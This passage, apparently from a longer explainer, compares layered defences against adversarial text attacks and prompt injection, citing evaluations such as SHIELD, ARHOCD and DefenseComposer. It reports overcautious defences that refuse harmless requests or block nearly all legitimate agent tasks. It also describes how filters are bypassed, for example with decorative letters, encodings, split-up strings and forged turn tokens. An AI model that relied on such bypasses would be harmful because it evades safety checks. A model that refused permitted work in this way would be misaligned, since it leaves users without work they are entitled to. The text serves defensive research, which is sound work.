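Le and colleagues tested three attacks on characters, ten on words and one on sentences, using four kinds of classifier and three datasets. The method improved accuracy under attack in 154 of the 168 combinations. It increased BERT's parameter count by about 8% and left its performance on ordinary text almost unchanged. The table shows BERT's accuracy, averaged over the three datasets, for one attack at each level.

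| Attack | Level | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character | 37% | 64% |
| TextFooler | Word | 26% | 53% |
| SCPNA | Sentence | 32% | 34% |

SCPNA rewrites sentences with fixed templates and is the only one of the 14 attacks that doesn't search, so SHIELD has no search to disrupt. This may explain SHIELD's poor result against SCPNA better than the level does, since SHIELD might have weakened a sentence-level attack that did search as much as it weakened the others. Le and colleagues also say that SHIELD mainly targets direct attacks, so an attacker who prepared the text on a different model might avoid much of its effect.

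### A detector tested at four levels

Attacks at different levels are also all meant to preserve the meaning of the text. Chai, Liu and colleagues built a defence on this in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025). A language model rewords each post several times, a classifier scores the original and the rewordings, and the system averages the scores. If an attacked post scores 0.2 for harm but four rewordings score 0.8 each, the average is 0.68, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags the post.

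Rewording can leave a fluent jailbreak working, but it is better suited to detecting harmful posts. A harmful post that keeps its meaning when reworded is still harmful, so each rewording gives the classifier another chance to recognise it. This requires a language model that will reword abuse. Many advanced models refuse, so Chai and colleagues used an open Llama model.

Attack success was measured on tweets about news events, which the classifier had to label as rumour or not. The mixed attack edits the most influential parts of a text at more than one level. ARText and EnsSel are earlier methods that combine several classifiers.

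| Defence | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| Rewording, one classifier | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 31.9% |
| ARText, five classifiers | 24.2% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| EnsSel, five classifiers | 17.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% | 21.9% | 19.8% | 24.4% |
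| Rewording, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% | 15.5% | 19.7% |

Rewording with one classifier has a better average than ARText but a worse maximum, the same reversal as in the invented forum. Rewording with five classifiers has both the best average and the best maximum, so a defender doesn't always have to choose between a good average and a good maximum.

Chai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer with $N$ rewordings:

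$$P(\text{correct})\ge 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\delta$ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. With $\sigma=0.3$, $\delta=0.2$ and ten rewordings, the limit is about 0.80. This isn't a certificate against attacks, because it assumes that the scores vary independently around a value on the correct side of the threshold. One model's rewordings of a post probably resemble each other, and the attacker chose the original because it scores badly.

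Their full detector, ARHOCD, gives less weight to a classifier whose scores vary widely between rewordings, and to a rewording on which the classifiers disagree. They trained the classifiers and the weighting alternately on character, word and sentence attacks. Those attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time against ARHOCD, and the mixed attack, which they had withheld from training, succeeded 13.2% of the time. The mixed attack succeeded 15.1% of the time against the best competing defence, and between 23% and 32% of the time against ARHOCD with only one of its five classifiers. Combining the classifiers therefore cut the mixed attack's success rate roughly in half.

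The test has two limitations. The mixed attack was new, but the training had largely covered the kinds of edit it combined, so the result doesn't show how ARHOCD would handle an attack at an unfamiliar level. Also, every defence in this comparison faced the same prepared set of attacked posts, even though Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector.

The method also needs much more computation than a single classifier. With ten rewordings, each post requires the language model to write ten texts and the five classifiers to run 55 times in total. Chai and colleagues consider the detector fast enough for practical use.

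### Combining defences with different strengths

A less demanding option is to pair two defences that fail on different attacks. Khan and P put their informed text cleaner in front of the version of Laya trained on four attack families. The last column gives the success rate of an attacker who picks the best of 34 strings for each text.

| Version of Laya | Clean accuracy | Withheld sentence attacks | Character edits and filler | Best of 34 |
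|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 87.1% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 87.0% |
| With the informed cleaner | 87.1% | 15.5% | 17.1% | 54.0% |
| Trained on the four families | 86.9% | 4.1% | 16.0% | 57.9% |
| Both | 86.9% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 34.6% |

The combination did better than either defence alone on every measure of attack success in the table, and adding the cleaner didn't reduce the trained model's clean accuracy. An attacker who could choose from 34 strings still succeeded on a third of the texts.

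Layered defences around chat models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a 2024 contest in which attackers faced system instructions, a filter written in code and a second filter based on a language model. The three layers reduced attack success from about 90% to 15–25%. Three of the four classes of successful attack relied on unusual formatting, numeric encodings or split-up strings, which a program can undo before filtering. The fourth worked through meaning, so it needed a defence that strictly separates the user's text from the system's instructions.

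### The order of the layers

Character cleaning should come before the tokeniser and before any filter that looks for particular words. Suppose a forum checks posts for a banned word before converting decorative letters to ordinary ones. A user who writes the word in decorative letters gets past the filter, and the converter then turns it into the banned word.

The order also matters within the cleaner. Mady and colleagues first replace look-alike letters and standardise punctuation, then normalise the Unicode and remove accents, then delete invisible characters, and finally reduce repeated spaces to one. If the cleaner reduced repeated spaces before deleting invisible characters, it would miss two spaces with an invisible character between them, and deleting that character would then leave a double space.

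Checks on meaning should come after cleaning, once the words are readable again. Keeping the original can still help, because cleaning removes evidence of tampering. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule engine for systems that connect language models to outside tools. The engine decodes common disguises and searches four versions of each text, including the original and a normalised copy, for 93 patterns. The paper also reports that the pipeline never called this engine in two of the tested configurations, so defenders should check that every layer runs.

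### How one layer can harm another

SmoothLLM's random typos can break an optimised suffix, but they can also damage the input to the next defence. Word-piece models cope badly with such typos, and a perplexity filter placed after the noise might reject harmless text, since a single typo can make a short sentence look very unusual. A spelling corrector placed there would undo the noise before it could disrupt the suffix. It is safer to give the altered copies only to the model whose answers are voted on, and to run the classifier and filter on the cleaned original.

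*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured conflicts between layered defences in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and banking. It arranged 13 defences against prompt injection into 65 ordered combinations of one to four, and tested each combination on 40 harmless tasks and 240 attacks.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
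|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| Boundary markers and fewer tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing and extraction of relevant text | 50.0% | 11.3% | 1.48 |
| Action check and removal of commands | 50.0% | 0.0% | 3.03 |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | about 3.1 |

The four-defence combination marks untrusted text, neutralises suspicious passages, checks the agent's proposed actions and removes anything that looks like a command. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only two of the 40 harmless tasks. With boundary markers and a restricted set of tools, one attack in 240 got through and the agent completed 31 tasks. When the researchers designed attacks around each combination, 8.0% succeeded in both cases, so by this measure the two extra layers added no protection.

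The researchers attribute 30 of the 38 failed tasks to conflicts between layers of defence. They found that paraphrasing could change wording that the action check needed, cleaning could remove facts that justified a legitimate action, and added markers could corrupt file names or trigger unnecessary cleaning. Repairing the points where one layer passed text to the next raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and there were still no successful attacks in the standard test.

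Training can create similar conflicts. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) examined 144 combinations of defences applied one after another to language models. A later defence could preserve, strengthen or weaken the protection from an earlier one, depending on the pair, the order and the model. Each combination was trained only once, so a particular conflict might not recur. Defences can also affect risks they weren't meant to address. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such interactions, gives the example of adversarial training making a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks. Most research tests one defence at a time, according to *Landseer* (2026), so there is little evidence about larger combinations.

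### The costs of extra layers

False alarms add up. If three filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless posts, independently of one another, together they block

$$1-0.95^3\approx 14\%$$

Even a single layer can make a model refuse too many harmless requests. The defensive prompt made audio models refuse nearly half of them. Defences can also slow a system down. In the DefenseComposer tests, an average harmless task took 15 seconds without a defence and more than 15 minutes with the action check and command removal.

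A system can send suspicious inputs to a person instead of blocking them. From a mixture of clean and attacked texts, Khan and P withheld the 20% that their check on option names scored as most suspicious. Accuracy on the remaining texts was 79.5%, compared with 67.7% when Laya answered everything, but a person would have to handle the withheld texts.

### When one level is enough

These drawbacks are a good reason to use a specialised defence where only one level is open to attack. A short username, for example, can contain look-alike letters but has hardly any room for a persuasive story, so character cleaning may be enough.

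Some specialised defences can block one route of attack completely. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins, and an attacker can try to forge one by typing its text form into a message. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) presents a tokeniser that never produces a reserved token from untrusted text. Of 16,415 altered spellings of these markers, 27.3% produced a reserved token without a defence, and none did with the new tokeniser. Filters that search for the markers also blocked all of them, but they delete or replace text that an honest user may need. The new tokeniser left the tokens of ordinary prompts unchanged.

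The case is weaker when attackers could use other levels but rarely do. In the invented forum, suppose that character and word attacks are equally common and that a share $s$ of all attacks rewrites whole sentences. Defence A then lets through $0.05(1-s)+0.50s$ of the attacks, and defence B lets through $0.23(1-s)+0.29s$. Defence A is better when $s$ is below about 46%, but $s$ is likely to rise once attackers notice that rewritten sentences get through.
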